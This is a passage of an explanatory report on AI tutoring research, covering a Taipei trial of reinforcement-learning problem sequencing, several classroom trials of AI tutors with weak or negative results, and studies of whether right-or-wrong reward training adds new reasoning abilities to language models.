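The rewards described so far changed the tutor model's replies. Reinforcement learning can also choose which exercise a student does next, without changing the chatbot. Chung, Zhang and colleagues tested this in a Python course at ten high schools in Taipei and reported it in *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, a draft posted in March 2026. Two of the researchers, Hamsa and Osbert Bastani, had also run the experiment in which students did worse after practising with plain GPT-4.

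The Taipei trial tested whether students learn more when an algorithm picks their problems. Every student in the trial used the same chatbot, GPT-4o with instructions not to give direct answers. The chatbot's weights didn't change, so the trial can't show a chatbot becoming more accurate.

### Three numbers for each student

The course had ten modules, each with a bank of 40 problems at four levels: easy, medium, hard and very hard. In each module, the platform estimated each student's knowledge state as the number of serious attempts the student would need on a standard problem, with fewer attempts meaning more skill.

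Three numbers determine the estimate. The student starts at c₁ + c₂ attempts and gradually approaches c₂, the best level the student can reach in that module. The third number, τ, is the student's learning speed. After each problem the estimate changes as follows:

new attempts = c₂ + (old attempts − c₂) × exp(−τ × (1.2 + difficulty))

Difficulty runs from 0 for easy to 3 for very hard. For a student with c₁ = 4, c₂ = 2 and τ = 0.2 whose estimate starts at 6 attempts, an easy problem lowers the estimate to 5.1 and a very hard one to 3.7. Chung and colleagues wrote this formula by hand to match patterns in a pilot study, and it assumes that harder problems always teach more, however unprepared the student is.

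### Counting serious attempts

Older systems often record only whether an answer was right and estimate only whether the student has learned the skill. That wouldn't have worked in this trial, where students could resubmit as often as they liked and had to solve each problem before moving on. Everyone therefore solved each problem eventually, but hardly anyone did on the first try.

The researchers therefore had a language model read each student's successive versions of the code and count the serious attempts. A change to the program's logic counted, but a corrected typo or a new space did not. This count explained 14% of the variation in students' results, compared with 8% for the raw number of submissions.

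Each student's true c₁, c₂ and τ were unknown, so the platform kept a list of plausible combinations taken from earlier students, each with a probability. After every problem, it raised the probability of the combinations that had predicted the observed number of attempts well and lowered the probability of the others. Suppose a student is equally likely to be a fast learner, who would need 4 attempts on average, or a slow learner, who would need 8. If the student needs only 3, the probability that they are a fast learner rises to 87%.

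At the start of a module, a separate model predicted from the student's earlier work whether they would be a fast or slow learner this time. Its inputs included past difficulty levels, time spent, serious attempts and a score for the quality of the student's chats with the chatbot. Students who asked for explanations scored higher than those who asked for answers.

These language-model signals brought mostly small gains. In a test on 102 cases from the pilot, the prediction model classified 73 correctly with them and 71 without, though it ranked students noticeably better with them. In simulations, they raised the planner's average reward from 0.935 to 0.942. The trial had no group whose problems were chosen without these signals, so it can't show that they improved exam results.

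### What the planner maximises

If the planner maximised only learning in this model, it would always choose a very hard problem. Chung and colleagues also wanted students to stay engaged, so they gave it another objective, drawing on the zone of proximal development, the idea that people learn best from tasks slightly beyond what they can already do.

The right difficulty depends on how much of the gap between the starting level and the ceiling remains. It is easy while more than 60% remains, then becomes medium at 60%, hard at 40% and very hard at 20%. A problem at the right level earns a reward of 1, and the reward falls by 0.25 for each level of mismatch. By these rules, the student with τ = 0.2 should first get a very hard problem on the sixth exercise, and a student with τ = 0.5 should get one on the third.

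To choose the next problem, the planner simulates 50 possible versions of the next ten problems for each of the four levels. It adds up the rewards in each simulation and picks the level with the highest average total. Once the student has solved the problem, the platform updates its estimate and the planner starts again.

The planner maximises agreement with a schedule that the researchers set by hand, not final exam results, so its reward is a proxy too. *Optimizing Representations and Policies for Question Sequencing using Reinforcement Learning* describes earlier work by Bassen and colleagues, who based the reward on the difference between scores before and after the course. That is closer to what a school wants, but it gives only one reward per student, at the end of the course, while the Taipei planner got one after every problem. The exam then served as an independent check on whether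 the Taipei schedule was good.

### The trial

The course ran for about five months in the first half of 2025, and 1,047 students enrolled. The researchers randomly assigned each student to the planner or to a fixed sequence that went from easy to hard within each module. Both groups watched the same lectures. Each student usually had to solve 15 problems per module and had to include at least two at each of the three higher levels.

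At the end, students sat a two-hour written exam at school, without digital devices. They predicted the output of short programs and wrote longer programs by hand. External graders marked the papers.

Among the 770 students in the main analysis, those with personalised sequences scored about 35.5 out of 100, 3.6 points higher than the others, who scored about 31.8. After adjustment for students' backgrounds and schools, the gain was 0.150 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from about 0.02 to 0.28, so the result is only just statistically significant. If the true effect were 0.15, a trial this precise would produce a statistically significant result only about 60% of the time, and significant results from such trials tend to overestimate the true effect.

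Beginners gained 0.215 standard deviations, while students who already knew some Python gained almost nothing (0.008). The fixed sequence may have suited the experienced students well enough already. But the difference between the two groups was not quite significant (p = 0.066), so another trial would have to test whether it is real.

The researchers also randomly gave the chatbot one of three teaching styles. One made students explain their reasoning, another stressed repeated practice, and the third had the chatbot act as a study companion. The style made no detectable difference to exam scores.

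### The students left out

The main analysis leaves out 277 students, more than a quarter of those who enrolled. Of these, 94 dropped out or missed the exam, and 29 came from one classroom where students had misunderstood the exam rules and the researchers flagged them for cheating. The researchers had provided for both exclusions in the plan they registered before the trial. The overall exclusion rate was nearly the same in the two groups, at 26.2% with the planner and 26.7% without it, which makes serious bias less likely.

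The other 154 were final-year students on a faster version of the course, and excluding them matters more. Because of technical delays, the planner started a month late for them, about halfway through their course. With these students included, the gain falls to 0.114 standard deviations and is no longer significant at the usual 5% level.

The exclusion is defensible, because the delay affected a whole year group and had nothing to do with who got which sequence. The estimate for the excluded students is slightly below zero, which is somewhat surprising after half a course with the planner, but there are too few of them to conclude much from it. For a school, 0.15 is the relevant estimate of what a working system can do, and 0.11 is more relevant if it expects the usual technical trouble.

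### More time, or harder problems?

The two groups solved almost the same number of problems, but the planner's students spent much longer on them. The Hechinger Report puts the difference at about three minutes per problem, or roughly an hour of practice per module compared with half an hour or less. In an interview with Knowledge at Wharton, Hamsa Bastani called the gains "essentially free" because they required no extra instruction time or work from teachers, though they did take more of the students' time.

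Chung and colleagues used a mediation analysis to estimate how much of the gain came from this extra effort. Time on the platform accounted for about 0.19 standard deviations, leaving a direct effect of −0.03, which is indistinguishable from zero. The number of attempts accounted for about 0.15, leaving a direct effect of 0.01. Taken at face value, these estimates imply that the planner worked entirely by getting students to practise more.

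But the trial did not randomise practice time. Motivated students may both practise longer and do better in exams for other reasons, and the researchers accept that their estimates may not be causal. They calculate that a moderate correlation of 0.3 between the unmeasured causes of practice time and those of exam scores would be enough to remove the mediated effect.

Time and attempts are also weak evidence of engagement, because the planner gave students harder problems on average, and harder problems take longer. In the simulations, the planner's average difficulty was 2.73 on a scale from 0 to 3, compared with 0.80 for the fixed sequence. The planner's average was nearly the same for fast learners (2.76) and slow ones (2.68), so it mostly moved everyone on to very hard problems sooner and did much less to treat students differently. The gap in difficulty may have been smaller in the actual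 trial, where the researchers describe the planner's problems as only somewhat harder.

Chung and colleagues argue against this explanation using their pilot, which had assigned difficulty at random. Average difficulty had no significant relationship with exam scores, and harder problems seemed to help mainly students who already knew Python, whereas in the main trial beginners gained most. The second point is some evidence against the explanation, but the analysis covered only 28 students. The estimated gain from one extra level of difficulty was 0.42 standard deviations, nearly three times the effect found in the main trial, with a standard error of 0.36. This estimate is far too imprecise to rule the explanation out. A third group with a fixed sequence that got harder faster would have shown whether students needed an individual plan or just fewer easy problems.

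### "Six to nine months of schooling"

Chung and colleagues write that, by some estimates, 0.15 standard deviations equals six to nine months of additional schooling. This is a surprising amount for a change to the homework in a five-month course. The conversion comes from *Equivalent Years of Schooling*, in which Evans and Yuan (2019) compared the reading skills of adults with different amounts of education in five low- and middle-income countries. They found that a year of school was associated with a gain of 0.15 to 0.21 standard deviations. For Taiwan, Chung and colleagues used a faster rate of 0.20 to 0.30 a year, which is typical of school systems such as those in the United States and Finland.

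As with the conversion for the Sierra Leone trial, the answer depends heavily on that choice, a weakness that NWEA's *Learning during COVID-19* also points out. An example in Baird and Pane (2019), in *Translating Standardized Effects of Education Programs Into More Interpretable Metrics*, equates 0.13 standard deviations with 0.22 years of learning, which implies a much faster normal rate:

| Assumed gain in a normal school year | What 0.15 standard deviations would equal |
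|---|---|
| 0.15 to 0.21 | 9 to 12 months |
| 0.20 to 0.30 | 6 to 9 months |
| 0.59 | 3 months |

The uncertainty in the trial widens the range further. At the researchers' own rate, the 95% interval runs from less than one month to about 17 months. The comparison is also odd, because adults' reading scores don't measure how much Python a teenager normally learns in a year. Chung told The Hechinger Report that the conversion was "not a perfect estimate", and Bastani told Knowledge at Wharton that the effect was hard to map precisely.

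RAND's *Research Rigor Is Undermined by Translating Into Years of Learning* (2019) recommends considering other measures, such as percentiles. A gain of 0.15 standard deviations would move a student from the middle of the group to about the 56th percentile, which is modest for one student but respectable for a school programme. *Interpreting Effect Sizes of Education Interventions* (Kraft, 2020) notes that effects that look small by the traditional benchmarks are large compared with those of most programmes tested in the field. Evans and Yuan cite a review of randomised trials in developing countries in which the median effect was 0.07.

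### The older record

Researchers have tried to order lessons with such methods since the 1960s. Doroudi, Aleven and Brunskill reviewed the results in *Where's the Reward?* (2019), which was the starting point for Chung and colleagues' survey. In 21 of the 41 studies, a sequence chosen by reinforcement learning did significantly better than every alternative tested. In ten there was no significant difference, and in one an alternative did better. Most of the others had mixed results or showed a benefit only for weaker students.

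Success depended heavily on the task. For vocabulary and other sets of separate facts, where the main decision is when to repeat an item, 11 of 14 studies succeeded. Psychologists have good models of forgetting, and the better models generally produced better sequences. When the algorithm had to order topics that built on one another, no study found that it beat all the alternatives. Only three of 15 classroom studies clearly succeeded.

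Many of the successful studies also used weak comparisons. Of the 24 that found a benefit for all students or for weaker ones, 17 had compared the algorithm only with random sequences or with other algorithms not known to work well. The Taipei trial used a stronger comparison, ordering exercises from easy to hard, as a sensible teacher might do anyway.

In other respects, the Taipei trial met several of the conditions that the review associates with success. The order of topics was fixed, so the planner chose only among four levels of difficulty. The planner's reward was based on a theory of learning, and more than half of the students were beginners. But the review also warns that several unsuccessful studies had tested their methods beforehand in a simulation built on a single model of the student, which made the methods look better than they were. Chung and colleagues' simulations used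 the same model as their planner, so its high score in them was weak evidence that it would help real students.

Later results remain mixed. In *Reinforcement Learning for the Adaptive Scheduling of Educational Activities*, Bassen and colleagues report that their method compared favourably with two others when they considered learning, the number of assignments and dropout together. Chung and colleagues' survey includes three trials that compared an adaptive method with problems in ascending order of difficulty, and none found a significant difference in test scores. But the largest had 212 students, far too few to reliably detect a gain of 0.15 standard deviations.

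## Trials in which AI tutors failed to raise results

Students gained from AI in Taipei and in Google's trial in Sierra Leone, but three other trials were less encouraging. None of the three compared a model before and after reinforcement learning, so they can't show whether such training helps. But many of the rewards for tutor models are based on the assumption that students learn more when a tutor coaches them instead of giving answers, and the trials provide some evidence about that. In two of them, the chatbot was instructed to coach students. In the third, the chatbot answered directly unless the instructor changed a setting.

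### Hints against answers

The experiment by Bastani and colleagues, published in *PNAS* in 2025, tests the assumption most directly because it included both plain GPT-4 and a version that guided students with hints. Guiding students was clearly better than giving them answers, since only plain GPT-4 lowered later exam results. But there was no clear difference in exam results between students who got hints and students who had practised alone, even though the hints group's practice scores were more than twice as high. A developer who used practice scores as the reward would have counted both chatbots as large improvements over no AI, although neither raised exam results.

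It isn't clear why the guided version brought no gain. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) suggests that students may have lost interest once they realised it wouldn't give them the answers. But the practice scores suggest that students got a lot of help from it, which is hard to reconcile with a loss of interest. The hints may have been enough to solve each practice problem without teaching students much that they could use in the exam.

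### Khanmigo in Tennessee

Khan Academy, a non-profit that offers online lessons and exercises, launched an AI tutor called Khanmigo in 2023. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) tested it over two school years in 18 middle schools in Hamilton County, Tennessee. The students, most of them below grade level in mathematics, already attended daily small-group remedial sessions of 25 to 40 minutes. In each school, the researchers randomly chose one or two of the three grades to spend these sessions on Khan Academy exercises with Khanmigo available. The other grades kept their usual remedial lessons.

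Khanmigo's settings in the trial stopped it from giving answers. It replied with hints, questions and step-by-step prompts about the exercise on the screen. For most of the trial, students had to open the chat themselves by clicking an icon or a suggested prompt such as "Tutor Me".

On a standard test the district gives three times a year, students in the Khanmigo grades gained 1.3 national percentile ranks more per term than students in the other grades, a difference that is barely statistically significant. Over a school year the gain was about 0.06 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from roughly −0.01 to 0.13. The gain was 0.02 in the first year and 0.08 in the second, when students practised more, though the difference between the years could be due to chance.

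These averages include students who had improved enough to leave the remedial sessions. For those still attending in the second year, Oreopoulos and Low estimate a gain of 0.14. They assume that students who left kept no benefit from the programme, so the estimate may be too high.

### Khan Academy with and without Khanmigo

The trial compared Khan Academy plus Khanmigo with what the schools did before, a mixture of small-group teaching, worksheets and other mathematics software. Fourteen of the 18 schools used some software in the comparison grades. Khan Academy therefore argues that the 0.14 could be the benefit of its products over rival tools. This is a fair reading, but the trial can't show which of the two products helped, because it had no third group using Khan Academy without Khanmigo.

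Oreopoulos and Low instead turned to earlier research on Khan Academy without AI, which used the same test but did not assign students at random. That research implies that ten hours of practice in a year raise scores by about 0.05 standard deviations on average, and by 0.09 in classrooms that turn practice into mastered skills most efficiently. In the trial, ten hours raised scores by about 0.07, which is about what one would expect from the exercises alone.

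This comparison is rough. The 95% interval for those ten hours runs from about zero to 0.15, so the data are also consistent with Khanmigo having doubled the value of practice. The earlier research also found smaller returns for weaker students, so 0.07 looks rather good for a remedial class. Oreopoulos and Low attribute this to supervised practice at set times, but Khanmigo could have contributed too. A large contribution seems unlikely, mainly because students used it so little.

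### How students used Khanmigo

For 563 students in the second year, the researchers could match every message to the exercise the student was working on. Of these students, 96% wrote to Khanmigo at least once, but the median student wrote to it on only a third of practice days and in 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. When students wrote after a mistake, they usually sent about three messages per conversation.

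| What students sent | Share of messages |
|---|---|
| A bare answer to one of Khanmigo's questions | 39.4% |
| A click on a suggested prompt | 24.2% |
| A mathematical question or a step of reasoning | 14.5% |
| "idk", a request for the answer or similar | 12.6% |
| Something unrelated, such as asking for a joke | 9.3% |

Oreopoulos and Low point out that the large share of bare answers is ambiguous. A student who types "48" may be making the least possible effort, or may be answering the tutor's question as intended. The low share of reasoning is easier to interpret, because it means students seldom explained a step or asked about something they didn't understand.

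In the Khanmigo grades, students who mastered more skills per week gained more on the test. Students who chatted more also gained slightly more, but this link vanished once the researchers controlled for mastered skills. They treat this as a sign that practice, not chatting, produced the gains. However, the link would also vanish if chatting raised scores by helping students master skills, so the evidence is weaker than it looks.

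### Low use and poor teaching

A tutor can fail to raise results because it teaches badly or because students rarely use it, and the average result looks the same in both cases. Suppose a tutor would raise results by 0.30 standard deviations, about the average for human tutoring programmes, if students consulted it after every mistake. If they consult it after only 17% of mistakes and the benefit shrinks in proportion, the average gain is 0.05. A worse tutor could produce the same average gain even if students consulted it after every mistake. Even a trial as large as the one in Tennessee can't reliably detect a gain of 0.05.

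Bad teaching and lack of use need different remedies. Reinforcement learning can address bad teaching because it can change the tutor's replies. In December 2026, for example, Tes' *AI tutors 'less effective' than humans for teaching maths* described a study in which one AI tool struggled to give students good feedback. But training Khanmigo to write better hints would not help a student who never opens the chat.

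Keen students may do well anyway, so comparing students who use a tutor a lot with those who hardly use it doesn't establish whether the tutor raises results. A better method is to randomise access to the tutor within one platform and design the lesson so that students have a reason to use it. Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues did this in the same Tennessee district with more than 6,000 middle-school students and a practice website called NUMI. One of them, Alp Sungu, had also worked on the experiment with plain and guided GPT-4.

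Each student used NUMI for one class period, with or without an AI tutor beside the exercise. The researchers also required a random half of the students to answer three questions in a row correctly before moving on. A student who merely got the answer from the tutor would then be stuck on the next question.

Students with the tutor worked more slowly and got through about one question fewer in the first exercise, but after a mistake, their next attempt was more often right. A week later, among students who had to get three answers right in a row, those with the tutor scored about three percentage points higher on a question of the type they had practised first, a gain that was only marginally significant. Scores were essentially the same on the matching question from a topic they hadn't practised. Oreopoulos and colleagues call the results modest.

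This suggests that an AI tutor can add some benefit to ordinary practice software when students work with it, so low use probably explains part of Khanmigo's result. It isn't evidence that heavier use would bring gains close to those of human tutoring.

The rule about three correct answers also shows that success during practice can be misleading. It raised the share of students who got three right in a row by 29 percentage points, but by itself it did not clearly improve results on the test a week later.

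### Getting students to use a tutor

Khan Academy's leaders reached a similar conclusion about use, calling Khanmigo "a non-event" for most students. At the end of January 2026, the company made the chat open automatically soon after an exercise page loaded. Oreopoulos and Low found no detectable change in how often students wrote to it, so having to click to open the chat wasn't the main obstacle. After the trial, the company made a larger redesign that brings Khanmigo into students' practice without their having to ask.

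Other AI tutors have the same problem. Susanna Loeb, who directs a Stanford centre for tutoring research, told LA School Report in *AI Tutors Not Yet a Replacement for Humans, Research Says* that the biggest finding so far is that "the take-up is very low". Stanford SCALE's *When Does AI Help Most With Tutoring?* describes a research brief which concluded that human oversight makes students engage more with AI tutors but doesn't raise their achievement.

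Low use isn't inevitable, though. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) describes Goblins, a mathematics website that was available to 6,000 middle-school students in Arizona. Teachers chose the problems, and students could speak to a cartoon version of their own teacher. Half of the students solved at least two problems a week, which is a high share for educational software. At the end of the year, these students scored 0.11 standard deviations higher than similar students who used Goblins less or not at all, but students weren't randomly assigned, so motivation may account for the difference.

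### A university assistant and lower grades

The third trial found a negative effect. Liu, Sweet and colleagues (2026), in *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement*, tested the University of Maryland's Virtual Study Assistant in autumn 2025 with 2,379 undergraduates and 30 instructors. The assistant was a version of GPT-4o that drew on each course's slides, readings and lecture recordings. The researchers grouped instructors who taught the same or similar courses and randomly gave half of them the assistant for their classes.

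Among sections of the same course, final grades were 0.37 standard deviations lower in those with the assistant. Participation on the university website where students submit work, take quizzes and join discussions was 0.90 standard deviations lower. A later version of the paper, *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance and Engagement*, reports that grades were 0.29 standard deviations lower across all courses, with weaker statistical support. In both samples, the estimated loss was more than twice as large for students whose parents had not been to college.

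The trial provides little evidence about coaching. The assistant had a tutor mode that guided students towards an answer, but by default it gave the answer, and only two instructors had tutor mode on at the end of term. About 74% of students' requests were for information, explanations or solutions, and only 0.7% were for feedback on their own work.

### Bartanen's criticism

Only about 15% of students with access ever used the assistant, and about 40% of those used it just once. Brendan Bartanen, an education professor, argues in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?* (2026) that a tool hardly anyone used should have had almost no effect, so the large negative results are not believable. He calls many of the original paper's main claims unsupported at best, and objects to the word "tutoring" for a chatbot that mostly answered one-off questions.

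The arithmetic supports him. If the 15% who used the assistant accounted for the whole drop of 0.29 standard deviations, their scores would have fallen by nearly 2 standard deviations on average. That would take a student from the middle of the class to about the 3rd percentile, in many cases after a single session.

The effect, if it is real, must therefore have reached students who never opened the assistant. The University of Maryland's *Fall 2025 AI Research Study* states that the findings held for those students. Perhaps having an official chatbot in the course made AI seem acceptable, and students turned to ChatGPT or did less of the coursework. But the same pattern would appear if the classes with the assistant differed from the others for an unrelated reason. Even with random assignment, such differences can be large by chance when there are only 15 instructors in each group. A few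 strict graders could shift the average, and an instructor who sets fewer online quizzes will automatically have lower participation.

The Maryland researchers do not appear to have answered Bartanen directly. The title of their paper's later version refers to "access to" an AI tutor instead of "AI tutoring", which better describes what they tested, but they don't describe the change as a reply. The university was already cautious before Bartanen's post. Its provost, Jennifer King Rice, who requested and co-authored the study, told Palmer (2026), in *Maryland AI Research Raised More Questions Than Answers*, "We don't have clear findings from the study." The university has put off offering the assistant to everyone.

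The safest conclusion is that making the assistant available had no visible benefit. The trial provides weak evidence that doing so lowered grades, and almost no evidence about how a tutor that coaches students would have affected them.

### Students who leave no transcript

An AI judge or a teacher who marks transcripts would have seen little of this. The Khanmigo records contain 56,362 exercise sessions with a mistake, and in 47,000 of them the student wrote nothing to the tutor. Those sessions have no transcript to mark, and the transcripts that do exist come disproportionately from students willing to ask for help.

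Even in the remaining sessions, a tutor can get good marks for a lesson that failed. In one exchange that Oreopoulos and Low paraphrase, a student asks for the answer and Khanmigo asks what the student notices about a rectangle's rows and columns. The student demands the answer again, because the exercise is already marked wrong and redoing it seems pointless. A judge checking for answer leakage would approve of Khanmigo's reply, although the student had given up.

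Transcripts would have been more useful in the experiment with GPT-4. A grader who penalised chatbots for giving answers away would have seen the plain chatbot do this and correctly preferred the guided version. But students who practised alone produced no transcripts, so only the exam could show that they had learned about as much as students with the guided version.

Training with a simulated student also fails to account for students who don't use the tutor, because a simulated student normally replies to every message. Suppose one tutor raises test scores by 0.30 standard deviations among students who use it, but only 17% do, while another raises them by 0.15 and half of the students use it. The first looks twice as good in simulation, but across a whole school it would raise the average score by about 0.05 standard deviations, compared with 0.075 for the second.

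Rewarding a tutor for getting more messages would be a poor solution, since flattery and easy answers also keep students chatting. A developer could instead wait some time after practice and then test, without AI, every student who was offered the tutor, including those who ignored it. These results would arrive too slowly to score each reply in training, but a school could still use them to choose between two finished tutors.

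## Training on right and wrong answers: does accuracy rise?

Rewards for tutor models mostly aim at better teaching. TutorRL, for example, had roughly the same mathematical ability after training as before. Developers who want a model to make fewer mistakes use a more direct reward, in a method called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. They give the model problems with known answers, and a program compares its final answer with the key or runs its code against a set of tests. Because no one's opinion is involved, flattery or a confident tone doesn't increase the reward.

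Models trained this way usually get more problems right on the first try. Researchers disagree about whether the models have learned anything new and about how much of the gain comes from the information in the reward.

### How a wrong attempt changes the model

Suppose a model makes eight attempts at 1/2 + 1/3, and four end in the correct answer, 5/6. GRPO gives every token in the right attempts an advantage of +1 and every token in the wrong ones −1. Two of the wrong attempts convert the fractions correctly to 3/6 and 2/6 but add 3 and 2 to get 6. The update makes both the addition error and the correct conversion before it less likely. *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger* (2026) points out that a right-or-wrong reward doesn't show which tokens or steps caused the failure.

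The other attempts partly correct for this. If all four right attempts contain the same conversion as the two wrong ones, training raises the conversion's probability four times and lowers it twice, but it only lowers the probability of the slip. Over many attempts, good steps tend to gain probability and bad steps tend to lose it. However, training doesn't penalize an error if the final answer is still right. Two mistakes that cancel out earn the same reward as sound working, which is a problem for a tutor model because students read the working as well as the answer.

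### One attempt or many: pass@k

Accuracy on a single attempt doesn't show what a model can do with several. Researchers therefore also report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is right, averaged over all the problems in a test. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then for that problem

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose one model solves each problem on 5% of its attempts, and another always solves 60% of the problems and never solves the rest. The first has a pass@1 of 5% and a pass@100 of 99.4%, while the second has 60% on both. The first model scores higher only when k is at least 18. The second model is better for a student who asks a question once, but a high k is more useful to a researcher who wants to know which problems a model can solve at all.

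In practice, researchers don't know p. They collect n attempts, count the c right ones, and calculate the chance that k attempts drawn at random from the n include a right one:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. With four attempts and one right answer, there are six possible pairs, and three of them don't include the right answer, so pass@2 is 50%.

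Lucky guesses raise pass@k more as k grows. Answers in the AIME, an American mathematics competition that many of these studies use, are whole numbers from 0 to 999. A program that guessed at random would score 0.1% on pass@1 but about 23% on pass@256.

### Training on wrong attempts alone

Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, tested how much a model can learn from its failures by themselves. They had Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model specialised in mathematics, make eight attempts at each of the 7,500 training problems in the MATH set. They then trained one version only on the right attempts, with a reward of +1, and another only on the wrong ones, with a reward of −1. For comparison, they also trained a version with GRPO, which uses both kinds of attempt. All figures are percentages:

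| Training | MATH, pass@1 | MATH, pass@256 | AIME 2025, pass@1 | AIME 2025, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| Right attempts only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| Wrong attempts only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |

The version trained only on wrong answers gained 12.5 points on MATH with one attempt, almost as much as GRPO. Its pass@256 did not fall, while the version trained only on right answers lost 5.7 points on that measure because it kept producing similar solutions. The AIME differences at 256 attempts are small, since the competition has 30 problems and the rise from 46.7% to 53.3% is two problems.

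It may seem odd that penalties alone can lead a model to right answers. They can because the probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to 100%, so other tokens gain whatever the penalised token loses. A model first gives each token a score and then converts the scores into probabilities. In a simplified version of the training objective, a wrong attempt changes the scores like this:

- the score of the token it used falls in proportion to p × (1 − p), where p is that token's probability;
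- the score of any other token rises in proportion to p × q, where q is that other token's probability.

Suppose a model about to write its answer gives 2/5 a probability of 50%, 5/6 a probability of 40% and everything else 10%. It answers 2/5, which is wrong, and one unrealistically large update lowers the probability of 2/5 to about 40% and raises that of 5/6 to about 50%. Nearly all the lost probability goes to 5/6 because it was already the most likely alternative. If 5/6 had started at 0.1%, it would have gained almost nothing. Zhu and colleagues therefore describe the method as refining what the model already knows.

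Tokens with a probability close to 100% hardly change. The score falls about 25 times less at p = 0.99 than at p = 0.5. Zhu and colleagues count this as an advantage because it protects grammar and basic facts that appear in wrong attempts. But it equally protects mistakes that the model makes with near certainty.

Their second model, Qwen3-4B, has a thinking mode, in which it reasons at length before answering, and an ordinary mode, in which it doesn't. They trained it in the ordinary mode. Training on wrong attempts brought its pass@1 on MATH to 94.0%, and GRPO brought it to 93.9%. But the untrained model already scored 94.5% in its thinking mode, so both methods had mostly made an existing ability available in the ordinary mode, which training on right attempts alone failed to do.

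With penalties alone, the model's performance declined noticeably after hundreds of updates. A version that also used the right attempts, at a tenth of the weight, avoided this decline and did about as well as the best alternatives on MATH, scoring 76.6% with one attempt per problem and 96.7% with 256.

### Does training add new abilities?

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that reinforcement learning mostly doesn't improve a model's capacity to reason. They compared pretrained Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion weights, and Llama 3.1 8B, with versions that other researchers had trained by GRPO on mathematics problems. The trained versions did better when the models had one attempt at each problem, but the pretrained models caught up and then overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On one benchmark,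 the pretrained 32-billion-weight model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts.

In the researchers' own training run, the share of training problems solved in a single attempt (pass@1) rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) fell. On the AIME, the untrained model could also solve nearly every problem that a trained model could. Training made right answers more frequent on those problems, but a few others could no longer be solved within the same number of attempts.

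Lucky guesses might explain such a pattern, so the researchers read the written reasoning for GSM8K problems that a model solved on fewer than 5% of attempts. The untrained model had solved 25 of these, and for 24 it had produced at least one solution with sound reasoning. It did the same for five out of six of the hardest AIME problems. Those samples are small, but the same pattern appeared in programming, where a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck.

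A drop in pass@256 can also mean that the model's answers have become less varied, which is different from losing an ability. Yue and colleagues tried to allow for this by making the trained model choose its tokens more randomly, which narrowed the gap slightly but didn't close it. They also found that a model can acquire new abilities by imitating a stronger one. A version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model, beat the untrained version at every value of k.

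In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) examined what changes in a model during training. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO, and its pass@1 on 120 AIME problems rose from 10.0% to 19.3%. They then had the base model write the solutions again, but replaced its next token with the trained model's wherever the two models' first choices differed. Replacing about 4% of tokens in this way recovered 90.5% of the gain.

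Some of those tokens have little to do with mathematics. The trained model began its answers with "Alright", and forcing the untrained model to begin with it raised accuracy to 13.2%, an increase equal to about a third of the full gain. The trained model also wrote "Wait" nearly six times per answer, usually before checking something. Forcing the untrained model to write "Wait" at fixed kinds of places cut its accuracy to 4.5%. The trained model had apparently learned when a check was useful, and forcing the word did not reproduce that timing.

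In a larger run, the trained and untrained models solved about the same share of problems within 256 attempts (61.4% and 61.6%), which agrees with Yue and colleagues' findings. A mixture of the two solved 67.5%, significantly more than the trained model but not clearly more than the untrained one. The mixture kept more of the untrained model's variety while benefiting from the trained model's choices. This shows that the trained model's own pass@256 can understate how useful its choices are, though Zhang and colleagues say it doesn't prove that training created new lines of reasoning.

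### The case for new abilities

In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) cite *ProRL* (2025) for the opposite view, that longer, carefully controlled training can extend the range of problems a model can solve. They start from the premise that a model trained with GRPO learns nothing from the reward when every attempt at a problem fails, so it learns least from the problems just beyond its reach.

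Their remedy has three steps, which they repeated three times:

1. The model attempts each problem up to 256 times, to show which ones it solves easily, rarely or never.
2. A teacher model supplies written solutions to ten problems that the model solves rarely and ten that it never solves, chosen close to the edge of its ability. The model then trains briefly on these solutions by imitation.
3. The model trains with ordinary GRPO on problems of suitable difficulty.

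The researchers tried this on five models from the Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek families. Pass@256 rose by an average of 9.8 points across those models and three mathematics tests. Of 538 cases in which a starting model had failed a problem in all 256 attempts, the version trained this way solved 226. Ordinary reinforcement learning lowered average pass@256 by 0.5 points, but its effects varied widely. It raised Qwen3-8B from 12% to 37% on AIME 2025 and lowered Llama 3.1 8B from 74% to 55% on MATH500.

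These results are weaker evidence for new abilities than they seem. The model received solutions from outside, and Yue and colleagues accept that imitation can add abilities. Cai and colleagues compared their method with the starting models and with ordinary reinforcement learning, but not with only imitating the same solutions, so the reinforcement learning may have added little.

The starting scores are also suspiciously low. Their Qwen3-8B solved only 12% of AIME 2025 within 256 attempts, while Zhang and colleagues found that the version with only pretraining solved 68% of the AIME problems from four years. A limit on answer length or trouble with the answer format may have lowered the starting scores. If so, the starting models could already have solved some of the "new" problems under better conditions.

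The evidence from small open models suggests that a right-or-wrong reward mostly makes a model more reliable on problems it could already sometimes solve. This still helps a tutor model, because a student usually sees only one answer. A rise in pass@1 from 10% to 19% means nearly twice as many right answers, whatever the change in pass@256. But a developer whose model never solves a certain kind of problem probably needs to provide worked solutions, start from a stronger model, or train on easier problems that lead up to it.

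### Gains from random rewards

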